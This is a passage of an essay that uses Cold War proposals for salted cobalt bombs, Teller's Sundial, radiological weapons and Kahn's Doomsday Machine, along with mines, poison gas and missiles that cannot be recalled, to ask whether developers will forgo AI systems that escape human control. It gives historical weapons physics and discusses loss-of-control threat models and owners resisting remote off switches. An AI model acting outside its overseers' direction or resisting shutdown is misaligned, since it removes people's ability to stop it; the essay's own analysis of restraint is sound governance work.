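# What unbuilt indiscriminate nuclear weapons suggest for forgoing uncontrollable AI capabilities

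## Which indiscriminate nuclear weapons were proposed and never built?

During the Cold War, physicists described nuclear weapons that would have burned or poisoned whole regions, perhaps the whole planet, with no way to confine the harm to one enemy. As far as the public knows, no state ever added such a weapon to its arsenal. Some people find this reassuring and conclude that nobody will build an uncontrollable AI either.

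An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer cannot later withdraw every copy. The feared outcome is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop it. Forgoing such a system would mean deciding not to build or release it despite being able to.

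The weapons themselves were of three rather different kinds.

### Salted bombs

A salted bomb is a nuclear weapon with an added material that the explosion turns into long-lasting radioactive fallout. The name comes from the expression about salting the earth so that nothing will grow there. Designers could use elements such as gold, tantalum, zinc and sodium, but cobalt made the idea famous.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing heavy forms of hydrogen, which releases a great many neutrons. In most designs, a layer of uranium near the fusion fuel absorbs many of these neutrons, splits, and adds to the blast. A cobalt bomb would have cobalt metal in place of this uranium, which would make the explosion weaker. Natural cobalt is all cobalt-59, a stable isotope. When a cobalt-59 nucleus captures a neutron, it becomes unstable cobalt-60. Each cobalt-60 nucleus eventually decays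 into stable nickel-60, giving off an electron and two highly penetrating gamma rays.

Cobalt-60 has a half-life of about 5.3 years, meaning that half of any quantity decays in that time. About 88 per cent is left after one year and about 27 per cent after ten. It takes about 53 years to fall to a thousandth of the original amount.

Ordinary nuclear bombs leave fallout too. One hour after detonation, the gamma radiation from the split uranium or plutonium of an equally powerful ordinary bomb is about 15,000 times as intense as the cobalt's. The two are about equal at six months, and at five years the cobalt's is 150 times as intense. People with a good shelter and enough food could hope to wait out the worst of ordinary fallout, but they would have no such hope with cobalt-60 over most of the contaminated ground.

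The same slow decay is why nobody could aim cobalt-60 fallout. The explosion vaporises the cobalt, and the fireball carries the vapour high into the air, where it cools, condenses with dust and debris, and drifts. The user chooses where the bomb goes off, but wind and rain determine where the fallout lands. Cobalt-60 loses almost none of its radioactivity during a week in the air. Sodium-24, another candidate for salting, has a half-life of 15 hours, so less than a two-thousandth of it remains after a week and it hardly matters where that lands.

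Fallout from much smaller explosions has travelled very far. Britain set off twelve nuclear devices in Australia between 1952 and 1957, the largest 98 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT). Ruff (2022) reports in *Health and environmental impacts of British nuclear test explosions in Australia* that the fallout contaminated the entire continent, including cities, except for its far southwestern corner. Ruff wrote for a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, and contamination can mean a very small dose. The finding is still strong evidence of how far wind carries fallout, even from devices that nobody designed to spread it.

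### Szilard's warning

The cobalt bomb began as a warning. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped bring the American government into atomic energy in 1939, described it in a radio discussion with three other scientists on 26 February 1950, soon after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. In the transcript, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* by Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950), Szilard says he wanted the broadcast because the President had told Americans that they were going to make hydrogen bombs but not what those bombs meant.

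The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) reprinted the discussion in April with a technical note by Szilard. On the air he had spoken only of "a radioactive element which will live for five years", but in the note he gave cobalt as an example. He had calculated that about fifty tons of neutrons, from some five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen, would kill everyone on earth if the resulting dust settled evenly. Each neutron converts one cobalt atom, which weighs about 59 times as much, so the scheme would also need roughly three thousand tons of cobalt. Szilard acknowledged that raw materials might set a limit. Scientists disagreed about whether the weapon was feasible, but what he said next about aim holds either way.

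Harrison Brown, a chemist on the panel, asked whether a country could use radioactivity to kill everybody in the United States without killing its own people. Szilard answered that this would take far fewer bombs than killing everyone in the world, but that the attacker would have to get the radioactive material to America. If the bombs were too big to deliver, the attacker would be tempted to explode them elsewhere and rely on the westerly winds. Szilard said nobody knew whether the winds would carry the material there, or would know for years. Brown then said it was ironic that killing the whole world was easier than killing part of it, and Szilard agreed.

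He did see one use for such a weapon, which was to threaten people with it. A country that was losing a long war could announce that it would kill everybody if the enemy advanced any further, and Szilard doubted that anyone would dare to call the bluff. (The strategist Herman Kahn later pushed this thought to its limit with his imaginary Doomsday Machine, which would carry out the threat automatically.)

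After the broadcast, David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, accused the four scientists of spreading hopelessness and perhaps giving the Russians ideas. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, an article about scientists who feared that exaggeration would cause public panic, reported Brown's description of radioactive isotopes drifting on the wind and killing people, animals and plants. Szilard replied in a letter that he would not shout "fire" at people looking for a hidden exit in a theatre, but that if the house was actually on fire he was against keeping it secret.

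Szilard proposed the cobalt bomb to alarm the public, and nothing in the broadcast suggests that any armed service had asked for one. This matters for the inference about AI, because counting the bomb as an example of government restraint would require evidence that officials considered building it and decided against it.

On 14 September 1957, at the Maralinga range in South Australia, British scientists exploded a nuclear bomb of about one kiloton that contained a small quantity of cobalt pellets. They hoped to work out how powerful the explosion had been from the amount of cobalt that turned radioactive. The method failed because the cobalt captured far fewer neutrons than they had predicted, and they did not try it again. *Operations Buffalo and Antler*, from the Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs, reports that some of the pellets were later found by accident on the range and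 that special aircraft carried them to Britain in large lead containers. The episode was careless, but the device was far from a salted bomb. No other case of cobalt in a nuclear device is publicly known, unless one counts Poseidon, a Russian torpedo about whose warhead there is much speculation.

### Sundial

Edward Teller, who invented the workable hydrogen bomb with Stanislaw Ulam, arrived at an indiscriminate weapon differently, by making the explosion bigger. Their design uses the radiation from a first bomb to compress and ignite a second. The second can then ignite a third, and in principle there is no limit to the number of stages.

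*An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) tells this story from declassified fragments. In July 1954, Teller told the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, that his laboratory at Livermore, California, was working on two devices. Gnomon would have a yield of 1,000 megatons, a megaton being a million tons of TNT, and was meant to set off Sundial, which would yield 10,000 megatons. The largest American test, a few months before, had reached 15 megatons. Sundial would have been two hundred times as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961. A 1963 study suggested that a weapon of Sundial's size, detonated 45 kilometres up, could start fires across an area 800 kilometres wide, about the size of France.

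The committee disliked the proposal. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes minutes in which one member was shocked at the thought of a device that "would contaminate the earth", while the chairman, I. I. Rabi, called the talk about it an advertising stunt. Rabi may have underestimated how serious Teller was. Livermore kept working on at least Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. A scientist who had known Teller well told Wellerstein that Teller was serious about the 10-gigaton bomb until he became enthusiastic about something else.

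Sundial is therefore a better test case than the cobalt bomb, because a laboratory actually had it on its programme and advisers were alarmed when they heard the proposal. But most of Teller's testimony is still classified, and a shocked remark in the minutes does not show that anyone decided to forgo the weapon.

### Radiological weapons

Radiological weapons are the most modest of the three and the only ones that states made. *Death Dust*, a comparative history of these programmes by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, defines a radiological weapon as one designed to disperse radioactive material without a nuclear detonation. An aerial bomb or an artillery shell could carry the material. Some planners wanted to use it to kill large numbers of people, and others wanted to sabotage a site or make ground too dangerous for the enemy to enter.

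The United States and the Soviet Union both tested radiological weapons, which the Soviet Union pursued for about a decade from 1947. Iraq developed and tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s. Britain did research, and there is circumstantial evidence that Egypt tried to buy the materials in the early 1960s. Potter and colleagues found no evidence that any country ever deployed a radiological weapon. One reason is that chemical and nuclear weapons did the same jobs better. Because three governments built and tested these weapons, "never built" is the wrong description. A comparable history for AI would include working prototypes, which makes the nuclear record less reassuring.

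The military planners wanted material that gave off strong gamma rays and had a half-life of at least several weeks but no more than about a year. Anything shorter-lived would decay in storage, and anything longer-lived would keep land radioactive long after an army wanted to use it again. Szilard had picked cobalt-60, whose half-life of 5.3 years suited a weapon for killing everyone but was well above the planners' range.

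### Aim, recall and blowback

A weapon or AI capability can be uncontrollable in three ways. Its user may be unable to aim it, meaning to confine its effects to the chosen targets or tasks. Its user may be unable to recall it, meaning to stop or undo it once it has been launched, released or started. Or it may cause blowback, meaning harm to the side that used it. A weapon can have one of these defects without the others. For example, a soldier can aim a rifle bullet but can't recall it.

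Neither the cobalt bomb nor Sundial could have been aimed. The wind would carry the cobalt bomb's fallout, and Sundial's fires would cover an area the size of a country even on a still day. A radiological weapon could be partly aimed. Its user could pick a road or an airfield and expect much of the material to land nearby, but the finer dust would drift, and the radiation would harm soldiers and civilians alike.

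Like most weapons, none of the three could be recalled after use, and that has rarely stopped anyone from building a weapon. The cobalt bomb differed in how long its harm would last. Crews with shielded bulldozers might scrape the topsoil off small areas, but elsewhere people would have to wait decades for the radiation to fade. By contrast, a radiological weapon of the kind the planners specified would fade to a thousandth of its strength in ten years at most, and in less than one year with the shortest-lived materials.

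Before use, however, all three weapons would have been entirely under their owners' control. An owner could guard a cobalt bomb for thirty years and then dismantle it, and the danger would begin only if somebody deliberately set it off. The comparison with AI is weakest here. An AI agent is useful only while it is running, so its owner can't benefit from it while keeping it in storage. For an open-weight model, the irrevocable step is publication, which a developer may take for ordinary commercial or scientific reasons without thinking of it as comparable to detonating a weapon.

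The weapons differed most in how much they would have harmed their own users. Szilard's worldwide version of the cobalt bomb would have killed its users along with everyone else, while a single cobalt bomb could have harmed them, depending on the weather. If the shocked adviser was right about contamination, Sundial would have harmed its owner wherever it went off. Users of a radiological weapon would mainly have had to keep their own troops off the ground they contaminated.

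The best-known story about blowback is about Teller, and Wellerstein repeats it from a colleague's recollection. At Los Alamos during the war, Teller kept a blackboard list of imaginary weapons and how each would be delivered. The delivery method for the last and largest was "Backyard", because a bomb that would probably kill everyone on earth could be set off anywhere. The joke depends on everyone knowing the outcome in advance. Someone who builds a powerful AI agent can't be certain of the outcome, may well believe that the system will do what they want, and has customers waiting for it.

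## Did loss of control keep these weapons from being built?

A weapon can stay unbuilt because nobody could control its effects, because it costs too much, or because nobody has a use for it. People who take comfort from these unbuilt weapons usually assume that governments held back for the first reason, in which case developers might hold back from an uncontrollable AI too. If the reason was cost or lack of use, we can infer little from the weapons' absence about how people would treat something uncontrollable that they badly wanted.

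### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

The best argument that control was decisive comes from Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In an essay for the journal *Daedalus* and in his book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn (1960) imagined a device, costing perhaps 10 billion dollars, that could destroy the earth. Its owner would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off. Kahn did not want anyone to build this. The introduction to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an excerpt from the book in Air Force Magazine, explains that he was caricaturing the orthodox view of the time, that any nuclear war would be total, automatic and unstoppable.

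Kahn thought that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on most of this list. Nothing could be more frightening. It is inexorable because its trigger signal would outrun the shock wave of any bomb sent to destroy it, and because nobody has to give the order, so nobody can lose their nerve. It is persuasive because anyone can understand what it does. It would probably cost little compared with what the superpowers already spent on weapons. Kahn even rated it fairly well on accidents. He thought the chance of an accidental or unauthorised explosion would still be too high to accept, but lower than for the missiles and airborne bombers of the day, which were complicated and scattered over many places.

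Kahn thought the Doomsday Machine was not controllable enough, for two reasons. First, it is automatic, so if deterrence fails or the computer's program contains a mistake, nobody can step in before everyone dies. Second, he doubted that the United States, NATO or possibly even the Soviet Union would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. This second objection would hold even if leaders made the decision instead of a computer, so a machine that obeyed its owners perfectly would still not be controllable enough for him. Only the first objection resembles the worry about an AI system that acts outside anyone's direction. The second is about how much power a few people should hold and how many would die if they misused it.

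Kahn believed that most decision makers would sooner run a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy a Doomsday Machine. He hadn't expected this, and had been wary of discussing the idea in case an overenthusiastic colonel made it an official requirement. But over two years of briefings, he found that almost everyone rejected it. Senior officers thought it looked unprofessional, and it also threatened them with a fourth military service. Senior civilians liked it even less.

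In the book, Kahn says he was surprised at the unanimity. But in the Daedalus essay he admits that more than a few scientists and engineers seemed attracted to the device, because they cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible. He found this disquieting, but thought that even such dedicated experts were unlikely to get the project started as long as it was expensive. Expense is a safeguard only if they need someone else to fund the project.

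The briefings are decent evidence of what officials felt, but weaker evidence of what they would have done. Nobody there had a budget, staff or reputation that depended on the Doomsday Machine, so they lost nothing by rejecting it. A more realistic choice that Kahn also discussed gives him some support. In it, a country can have either a nuclear force that no enemy can destroy but that carries a one per cent risk of accidental war, or a force that is safe from accidents but that a clever attack could defeat. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of highlights from Kahn's work, reports that most of the people Kahn had in mind preferred the vulnerable force. They were willing to give up some security for control, at least when somebody put the question to them that plainly.

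Governments were still willing to risk mass death. Kahn thought that the United States and NATO would reluctantly envisage one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence failed, partly because they regarded failure as remote. He also described a "Suicide Pact Machine", in which each side stands ready to destroy the other and neither buys any effective defence for its own society. He wrote that the United States had recently come extremely close to adopting this as official policy. Its main attraction over the Doomsday Machine was that the other side's weapons would do the killing, which Kahn observed that practical men seemed to prefer to being killed by their own. So they objected specifically to weapons that would kill their own side, and would accept a good deal of automatic killing by an enemy's weapons.

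### Satisfied powers and desperate ones

Kahn thought the machine's failure on control only partly explained why it wasn't built. Apart from moral and political reasons, and officials' repugnance for a device poised to strike their own population, the main reason he gave was that both superpowers were "status quo powers", satisfied with the world roughly as it was. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union had much and expected to get a lot more without running excessive risks.

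On this view, lack of control is a reason against a weapon mainly for people with a lot to lose. Kahn worried that within one to three decades the technology would be cheaper and that some country, as rich, capable and ready to gamble as Germany in 1933, would want it. With such a deterrent, that country could bully its neighbours as it pleased. Kahn thought China was the most likely candidate. Fifty years later, Wohlstetter judged that China had turned out better than Kahn feared, but that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fitted the description perfectly. As far as the public knows, none of these countries has built a Doomsday Machine. They may be less reckless than Wohlstetter supposed, or being satisfied with the world may never have been the main thing that held states back.

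An example from Kahn suggests that even an aggressor with few scruples has a practical reason to want control, because a threat is more useful if its owner can stop carrying it out once the victim gives in. Kahn imagined a desperate country starting a process that cooled the earth by five degrees a year and that only it could reverse. The country could make its threat clear gradually and show its resolve without actually committing suicide. Because the country could reverse the process, it would be a much better tool for blackmail than a device that kills everyone at once.

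### What ended the radiological programmes

Radiological weapons are a better test than Kahn's imaginary device because governments funded real programmes and then ended them. Potter and colleagues searched the archives for the reasons, and fear of losing control is barely part of their explanation.

In the United States, the scientists who promoted the weapons persuaded enough military and technical officials to get a testing programme, but not the wider armed services, Congress or the executive branch. The weapon had no compelling mission, and the programme lost the competition for money to chemical weapons, which were already established, and to the rapidly growing nuclear arsenal. Production was also a serious problem. The Americans had chosen tantalum-182 as their radioactive material, but Potter and colleagues explain in an interview about the research that the country had no dedicated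 facilities for making it, because plutonium for ordinary nuclear bombs had priority.

American intelligence also had a poor idea of how large the Soviet programme was. Had officials known, they might have felt more need to compete. If the United States held back because of this ignorance, it was lucky and hardly showing restraint.

The Soviet programme had more powerful supporters, but by 1958 its senior advocates were gone and it faded too. Competition from chemical and nuclear weapons, bureaucratic resistance and changing views of the foreign threat also weakened it. Potter and colleagues list health and safety as a lesser cause. In Britain, even the advocates came to admit that radiological weapons compared badly with chemical ones, and interest almost ended when the country tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1952. Iraq gave up later, after meeting technical and political obstacles.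 Egypt is a partial exception to the pattern, if it had a programme at all. Its effort seems to have depended on foreign help and one enterprising individual, and it ended for reasons unrelated to any progress towards a nuclear weapon.

No treaty kept these weapons from being built. The United States and the Soviet Union had ended their large radiological weapons programmes by the end of the 1950s. They later drafted a convention against such weapons but failed to get it adopted. Potter and colleagues add that no single theory accounts for all five countries.

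Control still played a part in this history. The planners ruled out long-lived materials, which amounted to asking for a weapon whose effects would end when it suited them. They could reject cobalt-60 on these grounds without being frightened of it, because a poison that soldiers can't confine or switch off is a worse tool for taking territory. Military usefulness and control overlap here, so it is hard to say that only one of them kept a weapon out of the arsenals.

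### Sundial and the salted bombs

The documents on the larger weapons are much thinner. They do not show who cancelled the planned test of Gnomon, Sundial's smaller companion, or why. The deciding factor may have been the advisers' alarm about contamination, a lack of money, the difficulty of delivering such an enormous weapon, or Teller's move to other projects. It is therefore speculation to cite Sundial as a weapon that a government gave up out of fear.

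There is also no public record of an American or Soviet decision against salted bombs. The reasons that ended the radiological programmes only partly apply to them. A radiological weapon needs radioactive material that is made beforehand in a reactor and decays in storage. A cobalt bomb avoids both problems, because ordinary cobalt doesn't decay and the explosion makes it radioactive. So production difficulties like those in the American radiological programme can't explain why nobody built one.

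Physicists at the time did not see feasibility as much of an obstacle either. Soon after Kahn's book appeared, *Time*'s Science section reported on an article in which the physicist W. H. Clark argued that both superpowers could already build bombs that came close to a Doomsday Machine, simply and fairly cheaply. *Time* reported his calculation that even a 20,000-megaton bomb salted with short-lived sodium would contaminate 200,000 square miles so heavily that people in basement shelters would die. Kahn's former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls, in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, that Kahn also thought he could design a relatively cheap Doomsday Machine that would be ready within ten years. Neither man had to build such a weapon, but their confident estimates still make it unlikely that these weapons went unbuilt because building them was impossible.

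The low military usefulness of these weapons explains more than loss of control does. Replacing uranium with cobalt makes a bomb less powerful, and for about the first six months its fallout is no more intense. The bomb would also contaminate land for decades, including any that the country using it hoped to occupy, so it would suit only an unusual war aim.

### What did anyone give up?

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, offers a useful test for such cases. It collects situations in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. The project's stated purpose is to learn when large incentives give way to ethical concerns, to risks for people who have no recourse,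 or to risks that the decision maker does not personally believe in.

From what is publicly known, the salted bomb fails this test because it offered its owner little that other nuclear weapons did not, and its worldwide version would have harmed the owner too. Kahn's list suggests that the Doomsday Machine would have been valuable as a deterrent, so there was some temptation to build it. It fails because the officials who recoiled from it were thinking at least partly of their own people, which is ordinary self-preservation. A radiological weapon fails because its sponsors stopped believing it was valuable. Sundial might pass if Livermore could have built a militarily useful device and advisers stopped it for the sake of the rest of the world, but the surviving minutes don't settle either point.

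The cases that AI Impacts has studied look quite different. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* study of geoengineering considers spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It estimates that this would directly cost 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and bring worldwide benefits of roughly 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century, with at least tens of billions a year for large countries. Large countries have not done it because there is too little research to know that the risks are small, and opposition from most climate scientists and some environmental groups has held back the research. In its companion study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts estimates that some countries accept up to tens of billions of dollars in net costs and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths each year to avoid the technology.

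These figures are rough and disputable, particularly the trillions. But if they are approximately right, societies sometimes turn down things of great value, and geoengineering is a better precedent for restraint over AI than the cobalt bomb. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) treats both cases, along with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, as examples of hesitation despite a strong incentive. The comparison with AI is still imperfect, because no company was already earning money from stratospheric spraying when opponents objected to it.

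Researchers who collect examples of technological restraint reply that later observers underestimate how often people have held back, because technologies that were considered and dropped leave little or no record. When observers do find a case, they tend to decide in hindsight that the technology was never really practical, and that governments would have raced for it if it had been. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, which few people in the early Cold War would have predicted.

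The warning is fair, and it applies to Sundial, since the missing documents don't prove that the bomb was useless. It applies less to the radiological findings, which rest on archives rather than hindsight. A long list of abandoned technologies will include many that people dropped because of cost, redundancy or bureaucratic infighting. Concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been the main reason in only a few. Such a list can reasonably support the claim that technologies stop for many reasons, but it doesn't show that danger is usually one of them.

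The same research suggests that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way. It was also easier when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the idea. Nuclear weapons designers could not sell a partly developed cobalt bomb, and they worked for governments that could tell them to stop. AI companies sell each generation of a system while they develop the next, and there are many of them, in several countries. Public aversion to AI may grow, but the other conditions are largely missing.

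### If the uncontrollable thing is also valuable

All the explanations so far can explain why nobody built a cobalt bomb, but they lead to different expectations about whether people would build something that nobody can reliably aim or recall and that many would pay for.

If lack of control was enough to stop the weapons, developers and governments should forgo AI capabilities they can't control, even if that means giving up a great deal. The best evidence for this is that Kahn's officials said they would rather risk a surprise attack than own a Doomsday Machine. But those officials all agreed on what the machine would do if it went off, whereas AI developers disagree about whether a given system would escape control at all. A developer who thinks the chance is small will not see the system as a Doomsday Machine.

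If restraint came mainly from satisfaction with the status quo, a company or country that was comfortably ahead might hold back, while one that was falling behind would gamble. A leader could also quickly lose that comfort once it saw a rival catching up. If the main barrier was getting sceptical officials to approve an expensive project, restraint would weaken as the work became cheaper or as enthusiasts gained control of their own budgets.

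The radiological programmes are the strongest evidence because they received funding and produced prototypes, and they ended mainly because other weapons worked better. If AI follows that pattern, developers will drop an uncontrollable capability when a safer system can do the same work at a similar price. Without such a substitute, they will probably build it and try to improve their control over it along the way. Customers may insist on some of that control because they don't want an agent to destroy their own files, but they have much less reason to insist on it when the damage falls on strangers.

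## Have states built other weapons that they could not aim or recall?

Since 1900, governments have released gas into the wind, set mines adrift at sea and deployed thousands of nuclear missiles that nobody can stop after launch. They accepted a lack of control in weapons they found useful, so it does not by itself explain why they left the cobalt bomb alone.

We found the cases here by searching for counterexamples. In each one, a state wanted a weapon or launch system even though it lacked aim, recall or safety for the user. A few such cases are enough to refute the claim that states reliably forgo such systems, but they can't show how often states hold back, because a search for existing weapons will mostly miss the ones states chose not to build. There is also no obvious way to count cases, since ballistic missiles could count as one case or as a separate case for each country that decided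 to build them. The decisions also influenced each other. After Germany used gas, Britain and France followed within months.

### Poison gas

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. They could hardly aim the gas and had to wait for the right wind. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army on the Western Front, noted in his diary that the wind there usually blew towards the Germans, so the enemy would be able to use gas far more often. Germany went ahead despite this risk because it hoped gas would break the deadlock of trench warfare. When the British released their own chlorine at Loos that September, some of it drifted back over British soldiers.

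In an 1899 treaty that was already in force, governments had renounced projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gases. The treaty did not cover gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited that gap, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a review of attempts to limit weapons since ancient times.

Both sides then tried to aim the gas better. They put it into artillery shells that burst over the enemy's lines, so they no longer needed the wind to carry it across. By 1918, shells delivered most of the gas.

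The later history of gas is more encouraging. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, and in the Second World War the main European armies did not use it against each other on the battlefield, although they had large stocks. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the armies gave up a real military advantage, because even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. They think many more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered, and they attribute the restraint mainly to fear of reprisal. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it.

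So states can refrain from using a weapon even when it would be useful. But these states had already built the weapon and kept it ready, and their restraint depended on facing an enemy who could use the same weapon against them.

### Drifting sea mines

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever the ship belongs to. An anchored mine at least stays where its user put it, but an unanchored one drifts with the current and may sink a neutral merchant ship, or one of the user's own, months later. Navies still wanted mines because they were a cheap way to threaten a stronger fleet, and because a retreating ship could drop unanchored ones in the path of its pursuers.

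Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept killing people after the war ended. At the Hague conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation said that five or six hundred Chinese had died this way. The delegates still did not ban mines. They wrote in the preamble to their convention that the existing state of affairs made a ban impossible but that restrictions were desirable.

The convention's main restriction was a time limit. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stopped controlling it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo as soon as it missed. These rules were well designed because they took away little that a navy wanted. An hour is long enough for a mine to hit a pursuing ship, and a mine that is still live a week later mostly endangers bystanders.

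The rest of the convention had many loopholes. States without mines of this kind had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. Governments could not mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping, but they could do so if they named another object. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it did influence the customary law on sea mines. Navies laid hundreds of thousands of mines in the two world wars.

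### Anti-personnel landmines

Soldiers choose where to lay an anti-personnel mine, but they can't control who steps on it, and the victim may be a farmer thirty years later. Mines can in principle be recalled, but only by finding and clearing them one at a time. Their military benefit is that they let a small army slow down a large one along a frontier it couldn't otherwise hold.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines, and more than 160 states joined. Scharre and Lamberth think its apparent simplicity helped. By their count, complete bans have mostly held, while rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarines and bombing, broke down in wartime as states stretched the exceptions. The landmine treaty also has complicated exceptions, but its drafters put them in the definitions, where they weakened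 the stigma against mines less.

The United States, Russia and China never joined, but many governments gave up and destroyed a weapon that their armies considered useful, largely because it harmed civilians. This is a better precedent for restraint than any of the unbuilt nuclear weapons.

The precedent has recently weakened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five treaty members that border Russia decided to leave. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Their governments argued that they could not safely forgo a weapon that Russia was using on a large scale. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave during a war.

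The governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty valued mines more because they had become more afraid of an invasion. Mines were no easier to control than they had been in 1997.

Some armies tried a compromise much like the one-hour rule at sea. A 1996 protocol to another weapons treaty requires mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must make nearly all the rest inert within 120 days. The United States has favoured mines of this type, which stop working when their batteries go flat. Either a soldier or a child can still set them off, but they stop being dangerous much sooner than other mines.

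### Missiles without a recall button

A bomber crew can turn back if the order changes, but Allen and Levin (2024) state in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate any American land-based, sea-based or cruise missile once it is on its way. A missile launched from the United States would take about half an hour to reach Russia, and nobody could stop it in that time, even if the launch was a mistake.

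Engineers know how to destroy a missile after launch. Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, looked for a similar system on deployed American missiles and found none. He also searched the archives of the Air Force and several contractors, and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea. Yet in a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Frankel pointed out that the American government had never deployed equipment that could do so.

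The military objected to a self-destruct mechanism because an enemy might trigger it. Allen and Levin cite General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Power warned that enemy agents could use the mechanism to turn the missiles into duds. His command feared that the Soviets might blow up the whole force in flight. A country whose enemy can disable its missiles has no deterrent, so on this view the lack of a recall mechanism was part of what made the missiles valuable.

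Frankel, a physicist, thought that designers could meet this objection. In his scheme, each missile would hold a random number, and satellites would relay a destruct signal that worked only if it contained the same number. He calculated that a 12-watt satellite transmitter would be powerful enough. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so if the missile allowed a hundred guesses before rejecting all further signals, an enemy's chance of guessing the number would be about one in 43 million.

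Spies stealing the destruct codes were a bigger problem than someone guessing them. Frankel proposed splitting each code among several centres so that no single thief could get all of it. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. In response, Frankel proposed another code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. A president who had irrevocably decided on war could send it, making any stolen destruct code useless.

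For such a system to work, the target country would also have to know that the missile was harmless. Quietly disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted the warhead to blow up in space, where the target country could confirm the explosion with its own instruments.

Retired submarine commanders objected to Frankel that the equipment would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. Another objection was that a president who believed he could abort an attack might be more willing to start one as a bluff, although Frankel thought this unlikely. Allen, a retired general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that modern encryption has made the case for a recall system much stronger. They want the Pentagon to include one in its new Sentinel missile. When they wrote, 34 years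 after Frankel, the United States still had no such system.

The engineering argument looks sound for the radio link, but it is harder to prove that no insider or hidden flaw could ever disable the whole force. The armed services have preferred a small risk of an irreversible mistake to a small risk that their weapons would fail when needed. The owner of an AI system might resist a remote off switch for the same reason if rivals or hackers could gain access to it.

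### Locks before launch

American governments were more willing to add control before launch. A permissive action link is an electronic lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not work until someone enters a code that only a few people hold. Frankel says the lock's purpose is to separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting these locks to weapons it kept overseas, where an ally's soldiers or a rogue officer might have got hold of one. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes the locks and other safeguards, including sensors that keep a warhead from arming unless it has gone through the conditions of a real flight.

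The locks are a good example of making a dangerous weapon safer instead of giving it up, but they came late. The United States had some 20,000 nuclear weapons before it fitted the first locks, and in 1990 the thousands on its naval vessels still had none. Frankel saw the same pattern in steam engines, cars and aeroplanes, whose builders worried about performance before safety.

A lock can only stop people who don't have the code. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, although the public believed that only the presidents did. An Arms Control Association article reports that the US Air Force requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make a launch far easier to block than to enable. Neither these safeguards nor a lock can stop a missile after launch. The armed services accepted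 controls that left the weapon just as useful to its owner, but refused the one that might have made it less useful.

### Perimeter

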